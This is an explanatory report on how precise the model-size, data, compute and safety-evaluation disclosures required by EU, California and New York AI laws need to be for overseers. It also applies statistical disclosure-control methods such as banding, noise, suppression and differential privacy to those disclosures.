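# How Coarse Mandated AI Disclosures Can Be and Still Serve Safety Oversight

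## What AI developers must report, and how exactly

Companies that build large AI models must now give governments, business customers and the public information about the models' size, the data and computing power used to build them, and the results of their safety tests. The European Union has enforced duties of this kind since August 2026, two Californian laws took effect in January 2026, and a New York law follows in January 2027. The rules often let a company answer coarsely. It may tick a range even when it knows the exact number, round a count to a single digit, or publish only a summary of its test results.

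Coarsening means replacing an exact value with a less detailed one that is still true. Statistical agencies have done it for decades. If a county has only two steel mills and an agency publishes their combined output, each mill can subtract its own output to find its rival's. The agency therefore publishes a range instead, or merges the county with its neighbours. People can still use the coarser figure to estimate the region's steel output, but an inspector can't use it to check whether one mill has broken a production limit.

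AI developers treat the size of a model and of its training data as trade secrets because a competitor could use them to help build a similar model. Some details of safety tests would also help an attacker. But an overseer, meaning anyone who uses a disclosure to check safety, needs figures exact enough to reach a conclusion.

### The quantities

A language model consists of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts these numbers, which determine the model's output for a given input. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a model weight in almost the same terms. Small models have a few hundred million parameters, and the largest have more than a trillion. Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and large models learn from trillions of them. Developers measure other kinds of data in other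 units, such as images or hours of video.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. For a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a rule of thumb connects the three quantities:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

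The six is the number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations, or four, because the program computes one set of corrections for the parameters and another to pass back to the preceding layer.

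For a hypothetical dense model with 180 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens of training text, the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 6 × 1.8×10¹¹ × 1.4×10¹³, or about 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP.

The rule is approximate, and some of its errors are large. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so the calculation needs the number of active parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, using the total overstates the compute by a factor of twenty. A developer who trains on the same data several times processes more tokens than the dataset contains. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and learns from their scores, and the factor of six leaves out the operations used to generate those answers. Even so, anyone who knows two of the three quantities for a dense model can estimate the third, which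 lets an overseer check a developer's figures against one another but also lets a competitor work out a figure the developer withheld.

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, or tends to. Evaluators might measure how much a model helps a novice with laboratory work that could lead to a weapon, or check whether it can break into a computer network unaided. The result may be a score, a comparison with human experts, or a judgement that the model falls below a danger threshold the developer set in advance. These results have no common unit, so they are harder to coarsen systematically than a parameter count, and developers usually summarize them in prose.

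### What the laws require, and since when

Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the European Commission's guidelines define these as models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties under certain conditions. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and providers of such models must also evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission explains that these providers must notify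 it once they know that a model will belong to the most advanced class, even if the model is still in development.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 but became enforceable only on 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models, has been able to demand information, test models and order corrections. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. On 4 December the Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg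 report that Anthropic and OpenAI can expect EU investigations following incidents that came to light in the summer.

The Code of Practice, rather than the Act, sets how many digits a provider must give. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can show compliance by following the Code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency duties. The precision that the AI Office can expect from companies outside the Code is therefore less settled.

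Providers, including open-source ones, must also publish a summary of their training content using the Commission's template. According to the European Commission, they state the size of the data for each type of content within broad ranges, describe their datasets, and list the top 10 percent of the internet domains they scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

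*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no single US federal law aimed at the developers of highly capable AI systems, so the states have moved first. California's AB 2013 has been in force since 1 January 2026, though xAI has challenged it in court. The law covers generative AI systems that developers have offered to Californians since 2022, with exceptions for security, aviation and defence. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of the training data on their websites. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and the number of data points, "which may be in general ranges". The law doesn't specify how wide a general range can be. It also doesn't define "high-level" or provide a compliance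 mechanism, as Parker notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*.

California's other statute, SB 53, also took effect on 1 January 2026 and deals with catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks, issue transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes an approach in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify the claims. A year after the law passed, the paper still lists how detailed a framework should be among the open questions of implementation. It also reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in Illinois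 and New York.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of New York's version, the RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York and California now use the same thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains, and the heavier duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York counts operations from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely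 with California*.

RAISE requires a modest transparency report. Every frontier developer must state the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in one incident, to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or to over a billion dollars of damage. Large developers also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from their own internal use of frontier models. Neither the report nor the summary has to include a parameter count, a token count or a figure for training compute, even though a compute threshold determines who must report.

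From 2028, the New York state office that administers the Act must report annually, in anonymised and aggregated form, on the safety incidents it has reviewed.

### Three levels of precision in one form

The clearest case of deliberate coarsening is the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, in the Code's transparency chapter. The form uses tiered disclosure, which means giving different readers the same fact at different levels of precision. Its readers are the AI Office, member states' national competent authorities, and downstream providers, which are companies that build AI systems on someone else's model.

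| Quantity | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight bands | One of eight bands |
| Size of training, testing and validation data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | No figure |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No figure |
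| Training time | Calendar days and hardware days, at least one significant figure each | One of four ranges | No figure |
| Training energy | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | No figure |
| Compute for a benchmark task after training | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | No figure |

Significant figures are the leading digits of a number, so 2.4×10²⁵ has two. An order of magnitude is the power of ten alone, which in this example is 10²⁵. A band is a range within which the reported value falls. The eight bands for parameters are divided at 500 million, 5 billion, 15 billion, 50 billion, 100 billion, 500 billion and 1 trillion. Providers may give more digits than required.

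Which recipients get more detail varies by item. National authorities get the training energy as precisely as the AI Office does, but they get compute only as a power of ten. This is odd, because a training run's energy use depends heavily on its compute. Downstream providers learn a model's maximum input size, but national authorities do not. Presumably the drafters decided item by item what each reader needed.

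To see the effect of the tiers, suppose the provider of the invented model above gives the minimum precision throughout. The AI Office would see 1.8×10¹¹ parameters, 1.4×10¹³ tokens and 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP, and could confirm that six times the product of the first two figures matches the third. A national authority would see a band of 100 to 500 billion parameters, 1×10¹³ tokens and 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the top of that band is five times the bottom, the same check would catch only a gross error. A downstream provider would see the band but have nothing to check it against.

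Providers must record all this information, but under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), they release the items meant for the AI Office or national authorities only when the AI Office asks for them. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only the items "strictly necessary" for the task. National authorities must go through the AI Office under this procedure. Providers must make the items meant for downstream providers available to them without being asked. If downstream providers need more information to understand the model or meet their own legal duties, the provider should normally answer within 14 days. The form has no column for the public, although the Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information.

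The form also has no field for safety evaluation results. Providers of models with systemic risk document these in reports under the Code's safety and security chapter, which has no table specifying how many digits to give.

### Who reads the reports, and what they need to find out

The AI Office must decide whether a model belongs to the class with extra duties, which compute helps determine. It must then judge whether the provider has dealt adequately with the risks, for which it needs the evaluations. Its published interests so far lean towards the second task. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents occurred, where the EU was affected and how the companies changed their practices. It also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out that the most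 demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The three organisations want the EU to become able to verify such claims, including those about compute use and evaluation results. A figure too coarse to be proved wrong is of little help to a regulator trying to check whether a report is true.

National authorities have the narrower task of judging whether a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, complies with the law when its maker built it on another company's model. Much of this work is still to come, because EU legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Some of the authorities may not be ready. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the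 Commission about their single point of contact for market surveillance, according to a Chinese press report by 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

Downstream providers want to know whether they can safely build a model into a product and still meet their own obligations. Prighter's *Annex XII* reproduces the Act's list of what they must be told, which starts with the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policies and how it interacts with other hardware and software. A rough idea of the model's size seems enough for most of that. But these companies also observe the model in use every day, and the European Commission has opened a channel for them to report suspected violations by the model's provider.

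In California and New York, state officials need to know whether something has gone wrong, how serious it was, and whether the developer followed its published framework. For this, they depend far more on incident reports and risk summaries than on parameter counts.

Outside evaluators want to know whether they would get the same result if they ran the developer's test themselves, so they need to know the test conditions, such as how many attempts the model had and whether its safeguards were on. Researchers who follow the whole field compare models with one another and over time, for instance to see how fast training compute is growing or whether one developer tests less thoroughly than its rivals. The EU form has no column for either group. Unless a developer grants them access, they work from whatever it publishes.

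Some members of the public, such as photographers and newspapers, want to know whether a developer trained on their work. The names of scraped websites help them more than any total does. Consumers may want to compare products before choosing one. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) summarises the California Assembly's analysis of AB 2013, which gives this comparison as the law's purpose.

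Some of these questions need much more precise answers than others. Someone tracking growth over a decade can work with powers of ten. An official checking a model against a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can use a wide range if all of it lies on one side of the threshold, but cannot use even a narrow range that straddles it. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published by the research organisation GovAI, applies similar reasoning to the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. It bases the level of detail required on the documents' purpose, which is to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards are appropriate. The same approach fits parameter counts, compute figures and test results. For each overseer and each fact, it means working out how much detail a developer can remove before the overseer's question goes unanswered.

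## Ways to blur a number or a list

*The future of statistical disclosure control* (Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer, 2018) separates methods of protecting confidential figures that only remove detail, after which the data "are still true", from methods that alter the values and methods that replace real records with artificial ones. Whether the published data are still true matters to an AI developer because the developer is answering a legal question about itself.

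To show how each method works, this section uses an invented developer that trained a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 4.3×10²⁵ FLOP. The developer scraped text from 60,000 internet domains, and in a safety evaluation its model broke into 37 of 100 test computers unaided. All figures for invented developers, here and later, are illustrative.

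| Method | What the developer might publish | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 4×10²⁵ FLOP, to one significant figure | Yes |
| Banding | 100 to 500 billion parameters | Yes |
| Top-coding | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| Suppression | "Evaluation score withheld" | Yes |
| Aggregation | An average success rate of 22 percent over eight evaluations | Yes |
| Noise | 4.7×10²⁵ FLOP | No, unless the developer describes the noise |
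| Synthetic records | A list of 60,000 invented domains that resemble the real ones | No, unless the developer labels the list as synthetic |

### Removing detail

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024; hosted online by SDCTools) describes the practice of European statistical offices. Its chapter on individual records, *Microdata*, defines rounding as replacing a value with one of a fixed set of points, such as the multiples of 10. Each value goes to the nearest point. If the developer rounds its compute to the nearest 10²⁵, it publishes 4×10²⁵, and a reader who knows the rule can infer that the true figure is between 3.5×10²⁵ and 4.5×10²⁵.

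The handbook classes rounding among the methods that alter data, because the rounded number replaces the real one. In a disclosure, whether rounding alters the data depends on the wording. "4×10²⁵" alone is 7 percent too low, but "4×10²⁵ to one significant figure" is a short way of writing a range. Rounding may also remove no information. The developer's parameter count, 4×10¹¹, has only one significant figure to begin with, so the rounded count is exact, although a reader can't know that. Some companies round voluntarily. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025) mention in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* that Disneyland and Microsoft publish their headcounts only to the nearest thousand.

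With banding, the developer reports the range its value falls in. Someone other than the developer should set the limits of the ranges in advance. A developer that sets its own could write "390 to 410 billion parameters", which hides almost nothing, or "1 billion to 10 trillion", which is true but too wide to be useful. California's AB 2013 permits both answers because it sets no width for its ranges. The limits should also be the same for every developer. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) point out in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* that records coarsened in different ways are hard to add up.

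No single set of ranges suits every question, however. Jarmin and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Census Bureau, give the example that a study of extreme poverty needs quite different income ranges from a study of chief executives' pay. For training compute, an EU official needs a boundary between ranges at 10²⁵ FLOP and a New York official needs one at 10²⁶, because those are the legal thresholds.

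A developer can coarsen a list by merging its entries into broader categories. The handbook's example merges "statistician" and "mathematician" into one occupation, so that the only female statistician in a small town no longer stands out. The invented developer could replace its list of 60,000 domains with counts of news sites, discussion forums and so on. A newspaper would then learn that the developer had scraped news sites, but not whether its own was among them.

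Top-coding puts every value above a cut-off into a single open-ended band. *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, a primer for US federal agencies, illustrates it with a file in which every income over $100,000 appears only as ">100". Similarly, the developer could report "more than 10²⁵ FLOP", which would also be true of a model a hundred times larger. The highest parameter band on the EU form works the same way. Top-coding does not protect values below the cut-off. If a cut-off of a trillion parameters were the only protection, the invented developer would have to publish its exact count of 400 billion. According to Jarmin and colleagues, this is why top-coding could not protect the payroll figures in a confidential US database of businesses.

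Suppression leaves a figure out. The result is truthful as long as the reader can see that something is missing. The federal primer marks each missing entry in its tables with a D. The European Commission's top-10-percent rule for scraped domains is a form of suppression. Under that rule, the invented developer would list 6,000 domains and leave out 54,000.

Suppressing some figures can still mislead anyone who analyses the rest. Jarmin and colleagues note that the decision to suppress a figure depends on the figure itself, so the published figures are not a fair sample. If developers withheld scores only for tests on which their models did alarmingly well, the average published score would make the industry look safer than it is.

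Aggregation combines several values into a total or an average. The invented developer could average its score of 37 percent with the results of seven other evaluations and publish only the average, 22 percent. A regulator could instead add up the compute of all developers, much as New York will report safety incidents in aggregated form from 2028. An aggregate is true of the group but not of each member. In microaggregation, an agency sorts similar records into small groups and publishes the group's average for every member. Three developers whose models have 300, 400 and 560 billion parameters would each be listed with 420 billion, which keeps the total correct but makes all three entries wrong.

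### Altering the figure

Noise is random error, drawn from a known distribution, that someone deliberately adds to a figure. The simplest version adds an error of the same typical size to every value. SDCTools explains that this works badly for company data because the error heavily distorts small firms' figures but barely changes those of large firms, which are the easiest to recognise. Agencies therefore often multiply each value by a random factor instead. Suppose the developer draws this factor from a normal distribution with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so that about two draws in three fall between 0.9 and 1.1. If it draws 1.09, it publishes 4.7×10²⁵ FLOP in place of 4.3×10²⁵.

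Noise can protect a firm that makes up nearly all of a total. According to the federal primer, the Census Bureau multiplies each business's figures by a factor specific to that business before adding them up. A total dominated by one business therefore stays close to that business's altered figure rather than its true one. The errors tend to cancel out when many businesses contribute, so those totals are nearly right.

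Random rounding adds noise that is always smaller than the rounding interval. In the primer's method for rounding to multiples of five, a count is rounded up with probability r/5, where r is the remainder after dividing by five, and down otherwise. The developer's 37 successes leave a remainder of 2, so the developer would publish 40 with probability 2/5 and 35 with probability 3/5. Over many draws the average is 37. But a reader who sees 35 knows only that the true count is between 31 and 39, whereas with ordinary rounding it would be between 33 and 37. If an agency rounds each entry of a table separately, the rows may also fail to match their totals, and in the primer's words "it looks as if the agency cannot add". Controlled rounding fixes this by choosing the rounding directions together so that the entries add up to the totals.

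Agencies can't add random numbers to domain names, so they blur lists and categories in other ways. They may swap entries between records, or change each entry to another with a fixed probability. If two developers swapped a twentieth of their domains before publishing, a newspaper that found its site on one list could not be sure which of them had scraped it. According to the primer, swapped records carry no flag. This helps protect the data because an intruder can't be certain that any record is genuine, but it leaves honest readers with the same uncertainty.

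To make synthetic records, a statistician fits a model to the real records and draws artificial ones from it. This is pointless for a single number, because the result would be one random draw. It could work for the list of domains, because the invented sites would have the same mix of languages and subjects as the real ones. The reader gets only the patterns that the statistician put into the model, and SDCTools raises the question of whether it would be simpler to publish those patterns directly. A model that fits the real data too closely may also reproduce some of the real records.

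Synthetic records are more useful for preparing an analysis that will later be run on the real data. Jarmin and colleagues describe a synthetic version of the confidential US business database that researchers use in this way. Once they have developed an analysis, they ask the Census Bureau to run it on the real data, and the Bureau protects the results before releasing them to the researchers. Outside evaluators could do the same with synthetic versions of a developer's test records, provided that someone they trust ran the final analysis on the real ones.

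### Noise and the duty to report truthfully

A developer that used 4.3×10²⁵ FLOP and reports 4.7×10²⁵ has knowingly given a wrong answer. Alabama raised this objection against the US Census Bureau, which added noise to the detailed 2020 census counts that states use to draw voting districts. In its complaint, the State of Alabama (2021) argued that the law entitled states to true tabulations and that the Bureau would supply false ones. A district court refused to block the release, and Alabama dropped the suit (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Data privacy concerns could mean less race and ethnicity data*, 2026).

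The critics of noise have since won a ban on the practice through a Commerce Department memo, the subject of Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census*. A critique on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog points out that the ban covers newer methods as well as swapping, which the Bureau had used in its census publications since 1990. So a US agency that wanted AI developers to report noisy figures would be proposing a method the government has just forbidden its own statisticians to use.

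Adding noise also makes it harder for an overseer to prove that a report is false. If a developer reports a band and the true value lies outside it, an inspector can show that the report is false. With noise, almost any reported figure is possible. Suppose the invented developer wants to look smaller and publishes 3.4×10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector who later finds the true figure of 4.3×10²⁵ cannot prove that the developer lied, because with a standard deviation of 10 percent, about one honest draw in fifty would be at least that low.

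The problem is worse near a legal threshold. A model trained with 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP is above the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but the noise would put the published figure below it in nearly a third of draws. The Census Bureau avoided a similar problem in 2020 by adding no such noise to the state totals that determine each state's seats in Congress, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families. A regulator could likewise require an accurate answer on whether a model has crossed the threshold, even if it allowed noise in the figure itself.

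Publishing the noise distribution partly answers the objection. The statement "4.7×10²⁵ FLOP, after multiplication by a random factor with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1" is true, and a reader can use it to calculate a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3.9×10²⁵ to 5.8×10²⁵, which here contains the true value. Researchers who study many noisy figures at once can also correct for the noise. If its variance is a tenth of the variance of the original data, the variance of the published data will be 10 percent too high, and they can divide it by 1.1.

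Statistical agencies were slow to be open about their methods. Abowd and Hawes (2023) write in *21st Century Statistical Disclosure Limitation* that agencies conventionally kept the settings of their swapping and noise methods secret because they feared that disclosure would weaken the methods. The Census Bureau used secret swapping for the 2010 census, and Jarmin and colleagues found that people were generally unaware afterward that the data had been changed. For the 2020 census, the Bureau published its source code.

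Disclosing the size of the noise can itself reveal confidential information. The invented developer can safely disclose a standard deviation of 10 percent, but if it gave that standard deviation in operations, as 4.3×10²⁴ FLOP, anyone could multiply by ten and recover the true figure. Webb and colleagues faced a more complicated version of this problem with business data. The variance of the noise in their first method depends on the confidential values, so an agency can't release it. They therefore built a second method on top of the first, with a variance that is safe to publish.

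Publication can't show that the developer drew its random factor honestly, because the developer could keep drawing until it got a number it liked. A regulator could prevent this by drawing the factor itself, but it would then need the exact figure or some way to check the multiplication. Bands and stated rounding therefore seem better for a single company's answer to a legal question. Noise is easier to justify in tables that cover many companies, where the errors largely cancel.

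### Why an industry total hides so little

Adding up all the developers' figures protects each developer when there are many of similar size, but it fails when there are only two, as happened with the two steel mills. SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, the handbook's chapter on tables of sums, gives three rules for deciding when a total is safe to publish.

Suppose five developers used 60, 30, 3, 2 and 1 units of training compute, a total of 96.

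| Rule | The agency withholds the total if | Result for the five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | Fewer than n firms contribute; n is usually 3 | Five firms: publish |
| Dominance | The n largest firms account for more than k percent of the total | Largest firm, k = 90: 62.5 percent, publish. Two largest, k = 90: 93.75 percent, withhold |
| p-percent | The total minus the two largest contributions is less than p percent of the largest | p = 15: 6 is less than 9, withhold |

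The minimum-count rule prevents exact disclosure by subtraction, but it doesn't prevent close estimates. Here the developer with 30 units can subtract them from the total of 96 and learn that the largest developer used at most 66, which is 10 percent above the true figure. Nobody else acting alone can get as close from the total. The developer with 3 units gets an upper limit of 93, and an outsider gets 96. An agency therefore tests whether the second-largest firm can estimate the largest firm's figure too closely.

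The p-percent rule does this directly. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the agency withholds the total when

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left-hand side is the smaller firms' combined contribution, which is also the amount by which the second-largest firm overestimates the largest firm's figure. In the example it is 96 − 60 − 30 = 6. With p at 15, the overestimate must be at least 15 percent of 60, or 9, so the agency withholds the total. With p at 10, the minimum would be exactly 6, so the agency could publish the total.

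A dominance rule that checks only the largest firm's share can allow a total to be published even when one firm could use it to closely estimate another's figure. SDCTools gives an example in which the two largest firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. The largest has only half the total, far below a 90 percent limit, but the second can estimate its rival's figure to within 2 percent. Checking the combined share of the two largest firms solves this but sometimes withholds safe totals, and the handbook recommends the p-percent rule instead.

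Even this rule assumes that the second-largest firm knows nothing about the smaller ones except that their contributions aren't negative, which may be too hopeful in AI. Some developers publish the size and token count of their models, from which anyone can estimate the compute. If the three small developers in the example did so, the developer with 30 units could also subtract their 6 and arrive at exactly 60. A cloud company that rented computers to several developers would be in a similar position. Under the handbook's extended rule for such cases, the agency estimates how well outsiders already know the small contributions and requires a larger remainder the more they know.

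The handbook also insists that agencies keep the value of p secret, because a company that knows it can estimate a competitor's figure more closely. If the small firms in the example contributed 10 units instead of 6, the total would be 100 and would pass the test at 15 percent, so the agency would publish it. The second-largest developer could subtract its own 30 and conclude that the largest used at most 70. If it also knew that p was 15, it could work out that the agency would have withheld the total unless 70 were at least 1.15 times the largest developer's figure. That would lower the upper limit to 60.9, when the true figure is 60. An AI regulator would find this secrecy awkward, since neither developers nor the public could check that it had applied its rule properly.

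With so few firms, an agency can ask them for permission to publish. The federal primer calls this consent a waiver and describes it as most useful for small surveys. If the developer with 60 units in the original example agrees to publication, the agency only has to protect the one with 30. The remaining 6 units are more than 15 percent of 30, which is 4.5, so the agency can publish the total of 96.

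### Why hiding one figure means hiding others

Withholding an unsafe total is often not enough, because readers can use the sums in a table to work out the missing figure. Suppose a regulator publishes training compute by region and type of model, and the 96 units belong to the five developers above.

| | Language models | Image and video models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 96 | 40 | 136 |
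| Region B | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Region C | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Total | 166 | 95 | 261 |

If the regulator removes only the 96, a reader can recover it by subtracting 40 from 136. If it removes the 40 as well, the reader can still recover the 96 from the column, since 166 − 50 − 20 = 96. The regulator therefore also has to remove two figures from another row, such as the 20 and the 25 in Region C. The reader can then work out only that the first figure removed is between 71 and 116. The second-largest developer can subtract its own 30 from 116, but this gives it only a harmless upper limit of 86 for the largest developer. To protect one unsafe figure, the regulator has to remove three safe ones. Statisticians call these extra removals secondary or complementary suppressions.

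The regulator could have hidden Region B's row instead, but that would have withheld larger figures. A big table has an enormous number of possible patterns of hidden entries, so agencies use software to search for one that withholds little. They also need software to check the result. The federal primer takes an invented table with sixteen inner entries, six of them sensitive, and hides nine, with at least two in every row and column. A reader can still recover one of the sensitive entries exactly by adding two of the rows and subtracting two of the columns. Hiding a different nine protects all six and leaves seven entries in print. In the US government's quarterly tables of employment and wages, suppression removes more than half of the figures, according to Webb and colleagues.

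A single developer's report has the same weakness, because its parameters, tokens and compute are related, as a table's cells are to their total. If the invented developer reports its parameter count only as a band of 100 to 500 billion but publishes 1.8×10¹³ tokens and 4.3×10²⁵ FLOP, a competitor can divide the compute by six times the tokens and get 398 billion parameters. To prevent this, the developer would have to coarsen the token or compute figure as well.

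## What a blurred report still gives away

The competitor in that calculation already knew that the developer had trained a large model, and it learned the parameter count to within half a percent. Disclosure risk is how much a reader can learn about a protected value from a publication, given what the reader already knows. For a firm, most of the harm comes from a rival learning a value too precisely.

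### What a firm has to hide

Rivals care about the parameter count because it largely determines what a model costs to run. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) points out that the count sets the minimum computing power and memory a developer needs to serve the model, which drives price and speed. A rival that knows the count can estimate how far the developer could cut its prices before losing money.

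Rivals can already make rough estimates of a closed model's size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) reasoned that a model needs parameters to store facts, and tested models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. After calibrating the test on 93 models of known size, Li could estimate a closed model's size to within a factor of about three. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) reports an average error of about 53 percent for a different method, which also needs only ordinary customer access.

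Suppose a rival uses Li's method to estimate that the hypothetical developer's model has 400 billion parameters. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 130 billion to 1.2 trillion. Seeing the EU form's band of 100 to 500 billion would let the rival rule out everything above 500 billion. Disclosing the exact count would remove the remaining uncertainty.

Jarmin and colleagues compare three ways to measure such a risk. An absolute measure gives the reader's chance of being right after publication, so it counts the reader's prior knowledge against the publisher. A prior-to-posterior measure compares the reader's beliefs before and after publication. A counterfactual measure compares what the reader concludes from the published data with what they would have concluded if one person's record had been missing.

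The counterfactual measure is the basis of differential privacy, which researchers developed for data about people. If a clinic publishes statistics about its HIV patients, a person's presence in the data is itself a secret. Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one record can change the published result. Let M be a procedure that turns confidential data into a published result using some randomness. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible results,

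P(M(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₂) ∈ S)

When ε is 0.1 in differential privacy, including a given person's record makes any result at most about 11 percent more likely. The US standards agency NIST described differential privacy as quantifying the privacy risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset when it announced the draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). Differential privacy does not count harm from general findings. For example, a study that links smoking to cancer may raise insurance premiums for all smokers, including those who took no part.

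This guarantee suits firms badly, because to hide whether a firm is in the data, an agency must add noise as large as the biggest firm's contribution. Disneyland Resort in California has about 36,000 employees, and Webb and colleagues argue that enough noise to conceal its presence would make regional employment figures meaningless. If the agency added only enough noise to conceal one employee, a rival could still learn the resort's headcount almost exactly. The five developers used 96 units of compute in total, and hiding the largest would take noise on the scale of its 60 units.

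Earlier proposals for business data still tried to hide whether a firm was in the data, but gave larger firms weaker guarantees, which Webb and colleagues think policymakers would find hard to justify. Hiding a firm's presence also achieves little if the firm has a street address and advertises for customers. An AI developer that files a report under its own name has already revealed that it is in the data.

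### An interval around the true value

Webb and colleagues instead protect the value, starting from what a rival could find out without the published data. Someone who watches a small shop can estimate its headcount to within a few people, which is a small absolute error but a large percentage error. Disneyland's own rounded headcount is off by up to 500 people, which is little more than 1 percent.

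A survey shows the same pattern. Suppose nearly all of a firm's employees live in one region, and a rival surveys a tenth of the residents. If the firm has x employees, the rival's estimate of its headcount has a standard deviation of at most √(10x). That limit is 19 people for a firm of 36, about half its staff, and 600 people for a firm of 36,000, less than 2 percent of its staff.

The agency turns this pattern into a rule by choosing a neighbour function, written ψ, and a distance γ. Two possible values x and y are neighbours if

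|ψ(x) − ψ(y)| ≤ γ

The uncertainty interval around x contains all its neighbours, which are the values a reader should be unable to tell apart from x. If the neighbour function is the square root and γ is 0.5, the interval for a firm with 36 employees runs from 5.5² to 6.5², or about 30 to 42 employees, because the square root of 36 is 6.

| True headcount | Interval with the square root, γ = 0.5 | Interval with the logarithm, γ = 0.1 |
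|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 to 5.0 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| 36 | 30.2 to 42.2 | 32.6 to 39.8 |
| 360 | 341 to 379 | 326 to 398 |
| 36,000 | 35,811 to 36,190 | 32,574 to 39,786 |

The logarithm gives every firm an interval of about 10 percent either way, in line with the older percentage rules for tables. This doesn't hide the size of a shop with three employees, because 3 is the only whole number between 2.7 and 3.3. It is also too wide for Disneyland, whose own rounded figure is far more exact. Small firms therefore need an interval that is wide relative to their size, while large firms need one that covers enough employees in absolute terms. The square root gives the shop a range of two to five employees and Disneyland a range of about 190 either way.

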